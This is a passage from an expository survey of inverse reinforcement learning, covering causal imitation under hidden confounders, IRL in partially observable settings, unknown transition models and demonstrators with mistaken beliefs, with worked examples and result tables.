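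### When imitation survives a hidden variable

Copying experts may fail even if they are optimal. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider drone footage of motorway traffic that shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front. In their numerical example, the driver always responds correctly to the light and earns a reward of 1. The driver's actions look like coin tosses to the learner, and a policy that reproduces their frequencies perfectly earns 0.5.

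The tail light is a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both the action and the reward. Zhang and colleagues draw a causal diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. They call the expert's performance *imitable* if a policy computed from the data would achieve the same reward distribution in every model that fits the diagram. They prove that performance is imitable exactly when the learner can observe a set of variables that blocks every *back-door path*, meaning every connection between action and reward that begins with an arrow into the action. The learner then copies how often the expert takes each action given those variables.

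In the clinical example, blood pressure affects both treatment and recovery, and no recorded variable blocks that path. If doctors instead chose between two equally good drugs by the day of the week, leaving the day out of the data would do no harm.

A learner can do worse by using every available variable. In another motorway test, a car in the next lane braked in response to both the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affected the reward. Once a learner takes the braking into account, the light and the weather become statistically linked, because either could explain it. This link opens a previously blocked path between action and reward. A learner that ignored the braking matched the expert's reward distribution almost exactly, at a distance of 0.002, but the distance was 0.29 for a learner that used it.

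When no set of variables blocks the back-door paths, the learner may still succeed if it observes an intermediate result that carries the action's entire effect on the reward. It then looks for a policy that produces this result as often as the expert does, provided the data determine how its actions affect the result. In tasks with several steps, a later action can also make up for an earlier one. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) therefore exempts an action from the back-door condition if it no longer affects the reward once later actions follow the learned policy.

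Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this analysis from copying to IRL. In the formulation that Bareinboim and colleagues give, the learner solves

min over policies, max over rewards, of (expert's expected reward − policy's expected reward).

The maximum is over a known family of rewards for measured outcomes. The learner can estimate the expert's term by averaging over the data, but the policy's term depends on what the policy's actions would cause, and hidden confounding can obscure those effects. Suppose patients recover only if they receive the right treatment, which doctors choose using blood pressures that the records omit. The records then show 100% recovery under both A and B, even though giving A to everyone would cure only 25%. From these records, the learner can conclude only that A would cure between 25% and 100%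 of all patients, and B between 75% and 100%. B has the higher guaranteed cure rate, but the data don't guarantee that it would match the doctors' 100%.

Earlier methods require knowledge of the causal structure, which is often unavailable, so Ruan, Zhang and colleagues use partial identification in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. This gives a range for each causal effect instead of an exact value. Their method then solves a minimax problem to find a policy and a worst-case reward. Even when the effects are known exactly, this reward need not be the expert's own.

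Some influences are hidden from the expert as well as the learner. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat these influences as noise and separate them from variables that only the expert saw. They use the trajectory's history as an instrument, a variable that helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the noise.

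A learner that lacks information the expert had may do well under the conditions of the demonstrations but fail when those conditions change. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes in a wind it could not sense. The expert knew the robot's heading, while the learners had a compass that the wind disturbed. Three standard methods did about as well as their causal versions when the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations. When the pattern changed, the standard methods never reached the goal. The best causal method, which ignored the compass, succeeded in 59% of runs in the larger maze, against 56% for the expert. However, the researchers could supply a correct causal diagram because they had built the environment. With real recordings, someone has to draw the diagram from knowledge of the task.

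### Demonstrators who cannot see the state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes an agent that receives only clues about the state. It adds to the ordinary model a set of observations and the probability P(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent keeps a *belief* b, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it by Bayes' theorem:

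b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s), summing over current states s.

The belief summarises everything useful in the agent's history, so an optimal policy can depend on the belief alone.

In a standard test problem, a player faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. Listening gives −1 and lets the player hear a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. After one growl from the left, the player's belief that the tiger is there rises from 50% to 85%. Opening the right-hand door would then give 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average. After a second growl from the left, the belief is 97% and opening the right-hand door gives 6.7 on average. The best policy is to listen until one side has had two more growls than the other.

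This player still finds the tiger 3% of the times she opens a door. A learner that knew where the tiger was, and assumed that she knew too, would infer that she likes listening and is occasionally reckless.

### Inverse reinforcement learning in a POMDP

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) avoids this mistake by giving the learner the whole POMDP except the reward. The learner also receives either the demonstrator's policy or a record of the demonstrator's actions and observations, from which it can reconstruct each of the demonstrator's beliefs. A video of the doors would not be enough, because the learner has to know what the player heard.

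When the policy is available, Choi and Kim write it as a finite-state controller, a flowchart in which each node specifies an action and each observation leads to a next node. A reward explains the policy if no other policy earns more under it. Since there are infinitely many alternative policies and beliefs, the learner compares the policy with a finite number of alternatives, and only at beliefs that the demonstrator reaches. The table gives three ways of choosing the alternatives for a controller with N nodes, A actions and Z observations. In "Heaven/Hell", one of two locations is good and the other bad, and the agent can find out which is which by visiting a priest.

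| Alternatives | Number | Tiger | Heaven/Hell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a node's action and next nodes, separately for each node | N × A × Nᶻ (with z = Z) | 375 | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Generate every possible new node once | A × Nᶻ (with z = Z) | 75 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Change the next node for one observation at a time | at most N² × Z, if the policy uses every action | 39 | 3,260 |

The last method uses the witness theorem, which shows that if a set of useful nodes is incomplete, changing the next node for a single observation is enough to reveal an improvement. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear program then chooses among the solutions by margin, as in Ng and Russell's method, while keeping most rewards at zero. Only this method could handle Heaven/Hell, and it took 6.2 seconds.

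In four of five test problems, the learned reward led to a policy as good as the demonstrator's. In the fifth, where a rover samples rocks of unknown quality, the resulting policy scored 13.4 below the demonstrator's 21.1, even though the demonstrator's policy was also optimal under the learned reward. Matching the demonstrator's performance did not always mean identifying its goal. In Heaven/Hell, the learned reward function gave the agent a reward for each move along the demonstrator's route, including the detour to the priest, so a planner that already knew which location was good could still make the detour. As Choi and Kim acknowledge, the inequalities are necessary but not sufficient for optimality, because they cover only some policies and beliefs.

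When the learner is given trajectories instead of a policy, it repeatedly guesses a reward, solves the POMDP for it, and compares the resulting policy with the demonstrations. Two of Choi and Kim's three algorithms compare feature expectations, with each feature averaged over the belief. Given 2,000 trajectories per problem, these two matched the demonstrator in every problem except the rover problem, where they came close. The third algorithm compares estimated values and was less reliable. In the rover problem with 1,024 features, it scored −26.4, while the other two scored 17.8 and 19.1.

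That problem has only 129 states, yet each run with 1,024 features took about four to nine hours. Solving the intermediate POMDPs took 79% of the computing time on average across the experiments. Arora and Doshi note that solving POMDPs exactly is PSPACE-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently.

*Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) introduced a faster approximate solver for POMDPs orders of magnitude larger than Choi and Kim's. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) also reduces the need for demonstrations by giving the learner part of the task in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "never enter the ditch before reaching the road". The fitting problem remains non-convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that is only locally best.

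Choi and Kim's approach also requires the learner to know how good the demonstrator's senses are. Opening a door after one growl seems reckless for a player who hears correctly 85% of the time, but it is sensible for one who hears correctly 98% of the time, because it earns her 7.8 on average. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bayesian Stopping Time* (2020) removes this requirement for problems in which an agent gathers evidence and decides when to stop. It compares the agent's decisions across several environments, using inequalities that are necessary and sufficient for those decisions to be consistent with optimal behaviour, so the learner can test for optimality instead of assuming it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) develops the same approach, which also avoids solving a POMDP.

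## Unknown transition models

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that the learner knows the transition model. The learner needs it to work out where the demonstrator's other options would have led, because a choice reveals a preference only in comparison with its alternatives. If the dull road at the fork floods every other day, for example, drivers may avoid it for that reason alone. Maximum entropy IRL uses the model to predict how the demonstrator would behave under each candidate reward. Methods that start from action values use it to separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what follows.

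Demonstrations are a poor source for the transition model because they show only the results of actions the demonstrator took. A driver who takes the scenic road on 99 trips out of 100 provides 99 observations of where it leads and one of where the dull road leads. Demonstrations from a better demonstrator contain less information about the alternatives. Arora and Doshi define the resulting problem as IRL in which the learner knows the probabilities of only some of the possible transitions.

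### Estimating the model first

The simplest way to estimate an unknown transition model is to count the outcomes of each action in each state. If a guard robot tries to move forward 20 times and succeeds 18 times, the estimated success rate is 90%. MWAL, an algorithm Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published in 2007, does this for state-action pairs that occur more often than a set threshold. It treats every other pair as leading to an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave.

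If the absorbing state has a low reward, a planner keeps to familiar actions, which is a sensible precaution for an imitator but less helpful for inferring the reward. If the dull road appears to lead to this state, drivers would avoid it under almost any reward, so their choice of the scenic road is no longer evidence of what they like.

Bogert and Doshi instead transfer what the learner has seen to places it has not. In Bogert's account, each action has one intended next state, which the learner knows, and the action succeeds if all the components it relies on work. These components are called transition features, and

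P(intended next state | s, a) = Π p(τ), multiplying over the features τ that the action uses.

Suppose a robot has two wheels that each respond 90% of the time. A forward move needs both, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Because the robot has the same wheels everywhere, this estimate also applies in cells where the learner has never seen the robot. A pivot that uses only the right wheel should succeed 90% of the time, even if the learner has never seen one.

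The learner observes whether an action succeeds, but not whether each wheel responds. If an action that needs both wheels succeeds 81% of the time, each wheel might respond 90% of the time, or one might always respond and the other 81% of the time. Bogert and Doshi choose the feature probabilities with the highest total entropy, which here are 90% for each wheel. Further observations can correct this estimate. If observed pivots on the right wheel never fail, the left wheel must account for all the failures. In the patrolling experiment, the method correctly identified a damaged left wheel.

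The learner must also estimate where the robot ends up when an action fails. It compares several error models, such as spreading the remaining 19% probability evenly over all states or over the states that other actions would have led to, and keeps the one that makes the observed failures most likely.

This approach needs no extra recordings, and it can recover the whole transition model if the visible actions together use every feature. However, someone has to list the features and specify which actions use them. The product formula also assumes that features fail independently. If a slippery floor makes both wheels fail together 10% of the time, forward moves succeed 90% of the time. The learner then infers that each wheel works 95% of the time and overestimates the success rate of a one-wheel pivot, which is really 90%.

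### Estimating the model and the reward together

Demonstrators' choices also contain evidence about the transitions, which counting does not use. Suppose walkers receive a reward of 2 for reaching a hut. The road always gets them there but carries a penalty of 1. A forest track has no penalty but reaches the hut only with probability p, and otherwise the walk ends with no reward. For Boltzmann-rational walkers with β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the forest are 2p − 1. If 40% choose it, then 2p − 1 = log(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41, so p ≈ 0.30. The learner can infer this without seeing how any forest walk ended, provided the walkers know the true p.

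If the value of the hut is also unknown, the choices alone do not determine p. A hut worth 4 and a track that succeeds 65% of the time would produce the same 40%. Recorded outcomes can resolve the ambiguity. If three in ten of the forest walkers reach the hut, p is about 0.3 and the hut is worth about 2.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, combine both kinds of evidence in a method called SERD. It chooses the reward weights and transition parameters that maximise

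Σ [log π(a | s) + log P(s′ | s, a)], summing over recorded steps.

Counting uses only the second term to estimate the model. In SERD, the first term also depends on the transition parameters, because the demonstrator's policy does. Writing ∂ for the derivative with respect to any one parameter, the gradient of the first term follows from

∂ log π(a | s) = ∂Q(s, a) − Σ π(a′ | s) ∂Q(s, a′)

∂Q(s, a) = ∂r(s, a) + γ Σ ∂P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π(a′ | s′) ∂Q(s′, a′).

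The term with ∂P lets behaviour influence the model. Making a next state more likely raises an action's value in proportion to how good that state is. The last term carries effects back from later states. In the hut example, a learner that guesses p = 0.5 predicts that 50% of walkers will choose the forest. If only 40% do, the gradient for p is 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2 per walk, so the learner lowers its guess.

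SERD starts from a transition model estimated by counting observed transitions. In each round, it solves the soft Bellman equations, computes the derivatives and takes a step up the gradient. Herman and colleagues prove that the derivative computation converges, but the search can still stop at a local optimum, and every round requires solving a planning problem.

The researchers tested SERD on a grid laid over a satellite image, where a simulated demonstrator chose between shortcuts through forest and longer routes over open ground. Moves succeeded 80% of the time in the open and 30% in the forest. The learner fitted two reward weights and 45 transition parameters. SERD predicted the demonstrator's behaviour better than maximum entropy IRL with a transition model estimated by counting observed transitions, and needed far fewer demonstrations to do well. Its transition model was also more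 accurate, and it kept its advantage when the learned reward and transition model were transferred to a second image.

The test suited SERD. The demonstrator followed the softmax rule that the method assumes and knew the true transition probabilities, although SERD can in principle estimate a demonstrator's mistaken beliefs separately. All forest cells also shared the same transition parameters, so a few crossings in one cell gave information about all the others. SERD needs no data beyond the demonstrations, but without shared parameters, the ambiguity of the hut example would arise in every state.

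### Sampling instead of modelling

Relative entropy IRL, which Abdeslam Boularias, Jens Kober and Jan Peters introduced in 2011, replaces the model with additional trajectories from another known policy, such as choosing actions at random. It finds the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations while staying as close as possible to that of a baseline policy. If the samples come from the baseline itself, each trajectory's weight is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The transition probabilities are the same in both distributions, so they cancel out and the learner doesn't need to know them.

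A driver who tosses a coin at the fork makes equal numbers of scenic and dull trips. If a scenic trip has reward θ and a dull one has reward 0, the weighted share of scenic trips is e^θ / (e^θ + 1). This share matches the demonstrators' 73% at θ = 1. Maximum entropy IRL gives the same θ using a transition model.

But the samples have to include good behaviour. If a task requires the right choice at ten junctions with two exits each, only one random trip in 1,024 makes all ten choices correctly. Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2016, trains the sampling policy on the current reward so that later samples are more useful. It can also use a neural network to represent the reward. However, the learner has to keep running new policies on the real system or in a simulator, which is impossible if it has only old records.

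Weighting whole trajectories by their reward also brings back the bias towards risky actions that causal entropy removes. With a hut worth 2 and p = 0.3, the forest track is worth 0.6 on average, less than the road's 1. Trajectory weighting raises the track's value to log(0.3 × e² + 0.7) = 1.07, because walks that reach the hut get more weight, so the model would predict that most walkers choose the forest.

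In the tests by Herman and colleagues, relative entropy IRL did worse than maximum entropy IRL with a counted model, and they suggest that this is probably the reason. Relative entropy IRL was also at a disadvantage because only expert demonstrations were available, so they had to generate the additional trajectories from an estimated model.

### Adversarial IRL

Adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, trains a classifier on transitions, as frequency matching does, but gives the classifier a form that is meant to separate the reward from any potential added to it:

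D(s, a, s′) = exp f / (exp f + π(a | s)), where f = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s).

D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the demonstrator, and π is the learner's current policy. g is meant to represent the reward, and h to absorb the potential. Training alternates between D and π, with π trained on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s).

Suppose the demonstrator takes the scenic road 73% of the time and the learner 50%. The best classifier assigns a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.5) = 59% that a scenic trip came from the demonstrator, and 35% that a dull trip did. The learner's rewards are then +0.38 and −0.62, so the learner takes the scenic road more often. Once the learner takes it 73% of the time, the classifier can do no better than guess, and f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probability.

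Kang points out that a learner could have obtained these probabilities by counting choices. Recovering a reward from f takes four further conditions:

- The true reward and the function g depend only on the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The possible transitions cover all states and link them through shared choices. A corridor with no turnings fails this condition, because the agent never chooses between two next states.
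- Training reaches an exact equilibrium.

Under these conditions, g is the true reward plus a constant. Kang shows that each condition is needed. When transitions are random, for example, f depends on which next state occurs, but the demonstrator's choice probability does not, so the two may be impossible to match. A 2024 variant by Zhan and colleagues replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned transition model. This removes the mismatch, but the method again needs a transition model and still does not guarantee a unique reward.

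### Learning from logged transitions alone

A hospital or a bus company may have years of records but no safe way to try out new policies. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (Tossou and Dimitrakakis, 2013) adapts two earlier Bayesian models to this situation. The method does not estimate the dynamics, although adding a prior over transition models would have been the obvious extension.

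Their first method represents both the reward and the action values as weighted sums of features. On average, the value of a recorded step should equal its reward plus γ times the value of the next step. Least squares turns these conditions into v = Cw, where w contains the reward weights, v contains the value weights, and the matrix C depends only on the records. The learner then finds the w that makes the recorded choices most likely under a softmax policy. With a uniform prior, this problem is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. Their second method skips C and fits v directly, which gives a policy but no separate estimate of the reward.

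In three domains, including blackjack, the resulting policies outperformed most policies from methods that knew the dynamics. Tossou and Dimitrakakis did not measure the accuracy of the inferred rewards. Their first method also depends on its features to estimate the values of untried actions. If each state-action pair had a separate feature, there would be no equation for an untried action.

Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn) also fits action values to logged data. However, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain point out in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (2025) that these values need not satisfy the Bellman equation, so a reward calculated from them can be wrong. Kuchko's *DO-IQS* (2025) learns a transition model alongside the action values, partly to correct this. It is designed for decisions about when to stop, such as when to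 shut down a production system.

Kang and colleagues enforce the Bellman equation without estimating transition probabilities. Like many economists, they assume that the learner knows the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Two requirements then determine the action values in every state the demonstrator visits. The softmax policy must match the demonstrator's choices, and the anchor action's value must equal its known reward plus γ times the average value of the next state.

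The second requirement is hard to check because the data usually contain only one next state for each recorded step. Suppose an anchor action has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, its correct value is 4.5. Even with this value, each recorded transition gives an error of 4.5, or 20.25 when squared. Minimising this squared error would bias a learner towards giving the two next states values that are too similar, and more data would not help.

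Kang and colleagues therefore train a second function, ζ(s, a), to predict the average value of the next state, and use it to subtract the part of the error that is due to chance. The loss for each recorded transition is

−log π(a | s) + 1[a is the anchor] × {(r(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))²}.

In the example, ζ is 5 and the subtracted term is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, so the correct value has no remaining error. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternately improves ζ and Q, then computes the reward as Q − γζ. They prove that it converges to the global optimum if the function class is flexible enough and contains the true action values. The error in the estimated values then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions.

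They tested GLADIUS on a simulated version of a standard problem in economics. Each period, the manager of a bus company either pays for maintenance, which costs more as mileage increases, or pays a fixed cost to replace the engine. Two competing methods, Rust's original method from 1987 and a maximum likelihood method called ML-IRL, were given the true transition probabilities and the linear form of the reward. The others, which included SAmQ and behavioural cloning, were given only the logged data. SAmQ groups similar states together, while behavioural cloning only fits the choices. The table gives the average percentage error in the inferred rewards.

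| Method | Knew the transition model | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | yes | 3.62 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| ML-IRL | yes | 3.62 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| GLADIUS | no | 3.44 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| SAmQ | no | 4.92 | 1.55 | ran out of memory |
| IQ-Learn | no | 114.13 | 112.98 | 119.18 |
| Behavioural cloning | no | 80.55 | 72.17 | 46.45 |

GLADIUS beat methods that were given more information, on a measure that weights each error by how often the demonstrator was in that situation. Managers usually replaced engines at low mileage, so errors at high mileage counted for little. GLADIUS was less accurate in rarely visited states. With 1,000 buses, it estimated the reward for maintenance at mileage 10 as −9.36, when the true value was −10. The data contained no example of this decision. The two methods that were given the reward's linear form estimated about −10.1.

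When Kang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant variables to the state, GLADIUS's error with 1,000 buses rose to only 11%, even though there were now about 10¹³⁰ possible states.

A user who only wants to copy behaviour in the same environment may not need to infer a reward. Kang and colleagues argue that imitation is strictly easier than inferring a reward and expected behavioural cloning to do better at it, but their results were mixed. In a simulated moon landing, GLADIUS scored slightly higher than cloning with one or three demonstrations and slightly lower with seven.

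### What model-free methods still assume

These methods do not estimate transition probabilities, but they still depend on the dynamics. Relative entropy IRL and guided cost learning get their transitions by sampling, so they need access to the environment or suitable extra recordings. Adversarial IRL is guaranteed to recover the reward only in deterministic environments with a particular structure. In GLADIUS, ζ is a partial model of the dynamics, which predicts the value of the next state but not which state it will be. All of these methods also assume that the recorded state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.

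No method can make the inferred reward independent of the dynamics. The walkers' choices fit a hut worth 2 if the forest track succeeds 30% of the time, and a hut worth 4 if it succeeds 65% of the time, so someone has to observe or assume where the track leads. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues claim to identify rewards only in states that the demonstrator visits, and only if the anchor rewards are correct.

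The dynamics matter again when an analyst uses the inferred reward to make predictions. If the bus company receives a subsidy for new engines, the analyst can add it to the reward and find the new best policy from the old transitions. But if the company buys buses whose engines wear out more slowly, the old transitions no longer apply. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst then has to estimate a transition model.

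## Demonstrators with mistaken beliefs about the environment

A learner that does not know the transition model can observe more transitions, but this does not help when the demonstrator's own model is wrong. The recorded transitions follow the real model P, while the demonstrator chose its actions by valuing them under the model it believed in, P̂. A learner that uses P has to distort the reward to explain those choices.

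### The cliff path

Suppose a walker refuses to take a short path along a cliff, although it is worth 2 more to her than the safe detour if she does not slip. If she believes she would slip with probability p, and a fall carries a penalty C, her refusal makes sense only if pC is at least 2. The real probability is 0.1, so a learner that assumes she knows this infers a penalty of at least 20. If she believes the probability is 0.5, a penalty of 4 is enough to explain her refusal.

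The difference affects how a robot later plans for her. If the true cost of a fall is 4, the path's expected cost from falls is only 0.4, and the robot should take the path. A robot that has learned a cost of 20 would expect no net gain from the path. It would also reject a ladder that saves 0.9 and has a slip chance of 0.05, although the expected cost of slipping is only 0.2.

As with the hut and the forest track, a learner cannot separate a probability from a payoff by watching walkers' choices alone, however many it observes. For Boltzmann-rational walkers with β = 1, the log-odds of taking the path are 2 − pC, where p is the probability and C is the cost. If 27% take it, then pC = 3, which fits both a probability of 0.1 with a cost of 30 and a probability of 0.5 with a cost of 6. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result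 for any demonstrator whose behaviour can be explained by a slightly wrong reward. When a learner transfers the inferred reward to new dynamics, the demonstrator's shortfall adds to the error, and more demonstrations do not remove this part.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

The learner can separate the believed chance of a fall from its cost by observing the walkers in a task whose reward it already knows. Suppose they first play a game on the same path, wearing safety ropes. The path earns 2 points more than the detour, a slip loses 4, and the players care only about points. If half of them take the path, then 2 − 4p = 0, so they believe that p = 0.5. Players who believed the true chance of 0.1 would take the path 83% of the time. For the walkers without ropes, pC = 3, so the learner can conclude that a fall costs them 6.

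Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm called inverse soft Q-learning, which is a different method from IQ-Learn despite the name. It observes a user on several tasks with known rewards Rᵢ and looks for one believed model P̂, shared by all the tasks, and a set of action values Qᵢ for each task. It minimises

−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²,

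where δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)].

The first sum fits the action values to the user's recorded choices. The second, weighted by ρ, penalises violations of the soft Bellman equation and so ties the action values to the believed model. The formula does not use the states that actually followed the user's choices.

Demonstrations of a single task are rarely enough to identify what the user believes each action does. If the user always heads for the same target, a model in which every key leads to the best next square for that target may explain the data. Demonstrations with several targets rule this model out, because the same key cannot lead towards all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the believed outcomes of each action to outcomes that some action really has, as when a user confuses two keys. The algorithm could in principle also infer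 unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

They first tested it on simulated users in a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The users had the four arrow keys mixed up, so that "left" might move them down. The inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The restriction to real outcomes helped when the keys were mixed up in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the mix-up differed from square to square. In a second test, a simulated user steered an object as if it had no inertia, and so overshot the target or left the screen. The algorithm correctly inferred that the user expected the keys to set the object's velocity, when they really set its acceleration.

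The most relevant test for IRL used the users' inferred beliefs to learn an unknown reward. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed when it assumed that the confused users knew what the keys did, but learned accurate rewards when it used the inferred beliefs. A variant of SERD that estimated beliefs and rewards together, without the known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, which inferred beliefs from the known tasks first and then learned the reward.

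### Twelve people and a lunar lander

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of nine landing sites served as a task with known rewards. The algorithm searched 100 randomly drawn versions of the game's physics for those under which the players' actions made the most sense. The players acted as though gravity were weaker than it was, and the inferred physics ran more slowly than the real game.

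An assistant then used the inferred physics to predict where the player expected each key press to send the lander, and fired whichever thruster would come closest to that result in the real game. Each participant played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without, in an order that varied between participants. With the assistant, they landed far more often and crashed far less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

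These results show that the inferred physics was useful, but they are weaker evidence that the players believed in it. The assistant cut the lander's average speed by 30%, which would also help a player who understood gravity but reacted too slowly. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler model because the real one is too hard to compute with. The study did not infer the players' rewards, so the evidence that accounting for mistaken beliefs improves reward inference comes only from simulated users.

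*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on behaviour with known rewards, but uses it to learn how demonstrations relate to rewards, without specifying in advance what kind of mistake people make. However, the training demonstrations have to come from people who make the same kind of mistake as those whose rewards are being inferred.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists cannot easily set an animal's goals, so they often have to infer its beliefs and rewards from the same behaviour. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that the animal plans well, but with a model of the task that may be wrong. They simulated an animal foraging at two boxes, where food appears and disappears at random. A coloured light on each box is an unreliable clue to whether it contains food. Finding food adds 1 to the animal's reward, pressing the button that opens a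 box subtracts 0.3, and each move subtracts 0.2.

The simulated animal knew how the task worked but assumed the wrong probabilities. In the first box, food appeared with probability 0.15 per time step and disappeared with probability 0.05, but the animal assumed 0.2 and 0.1. The learner saw the colours and the animal's actions, and used expectation-maximization to infer the rest. The E-step estimates the probability the animal assigned, at each time step, to each box holding food. The M-step adjusts the assumed probabilities, the costs and the randomness of the animal's choices to make the observed actions more likely.

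After 5,000 time steps, most estimates were close to the true values, and the remaining errors offset each other. The fitted model overestimated how strongly the animal expected to find food, which on its own would predict too many button presses. It also overestimated the penalty for pressing, which lowered the predicted number. A second simulated animal with these fitted values behaved almost exactly like the first. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce the errors.

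More data can help here, unlike in the cliff example, because beliefs and costs affect behaviour in different ways. If the animal checks one box more often, a belief that food appears there more often can explain it, but the cost of pressing the button cannot, because it is the same at both boxes. This argument depends on the learner knowing the structure of the task and which quantities the animal might be wrong about.

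Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to continuous movement. Their test copied an experiment in which a subject sees a virtual firefly flash once and has to steer to the remembered spot, judging its own speed from the movement of the ground. Because solving this problem again for every candidate set of beliefs and rewards would be slow, they trained a single neural network that takes the beliefs and rewards as inputs and returns the best action. The learner then searched for the inputs that best explained 500 recorded trajectories, averaging over what the subject might have perceived, and recovered values close to the true ones.

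In both studies, the subjects were simulations that followed the assumed model. A real animal may plan badly as well as hold false beliefs, and the method would attribute any systematic planning error to the animal's beliefs or rewards.

### Rational expectations, or a known reward

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the probabilities that actually govern events. An analyst can then estimate the transition model from the records and use it as the demonstrator's beliefs too. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption. In the cliff example, it means that p is 0.1, so the analyst has to infer a cost of at least 20.

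The opposite approach is to fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, give a general framework in which the analyst decides which parts of a decision to hold fixed and which to infer. One quantity they infer is optimism, written here as κ. The demonstrator starts from neutral probabilities for several possible models of the world and tilts them:

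believed probability ∝ neutral probability × exp(κ × value of the action under that model).

Suppose the evidence gives a 10% chance that the cliff path is icy, that the walker will certainly fall if it is, and that a fall is known to reduce her reward by 4. With κ = −0.55, the icy model has weight 0.1 × e^2.2 = 0.9, the same as the dry one, so she acts as if the chance of ice were 50%. Her refusal therefore implies a κ of −0.55 or lower, which is pessimism. If a fall really reduced her reward by 20, she could refuse without being pessimistic, so the estimate of κ is reliable only if the fixed reward is correct. Jarrett and colleagues present such numbers as an "as-if" description of behaviour and make no claim about what people actually think.

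In professional sport, an analyst can specify the players' rewards with some confidence. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that a server wants only to win, and studied how leading players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They estimated the chance of success for each direction in two ways. The first estimate used the results of the points without assuming that the server chose well. The second used the same results but also required the server's choices to be close to optimal, so it can be treated as an estimate of what the server believed.

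The two sets of odds differed, and most servers could have done better. If Rafael Nadal chose his serve directions optimally under the first set, his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic would rise from 71% to 91.5%, provided that Djokovic did not adapt. Small mistakes matter because the scoring system magnifies them. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games. Errors in the estimated odds could exaggerate the gains from better choices, but Anderson and colleagues still found significant gains after allowing for this uncertainty. They attribute the poor choices mainly to incorrect beliefs, because the servers' choices were nearly optimal for the odds they seemed to believe in.

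Even with a known reward, the inferred beliefs depend on how the analyst assumes players plan. A model in which servers plan for the whole game implied that they were too pessimistic about their serves, and it usually fitted worse than a model in which they think only about the current point. The fitting procedure also biases the believed odds towards equality, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, because real servers vary their directions, while a player who always picks the best option would vary them only if all directions seemed equally good. A server who knows that one direction is better but varies his serves to stop the receiver adapting could therefore appear to have false beliefs.

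### When the demonstrator's world is different

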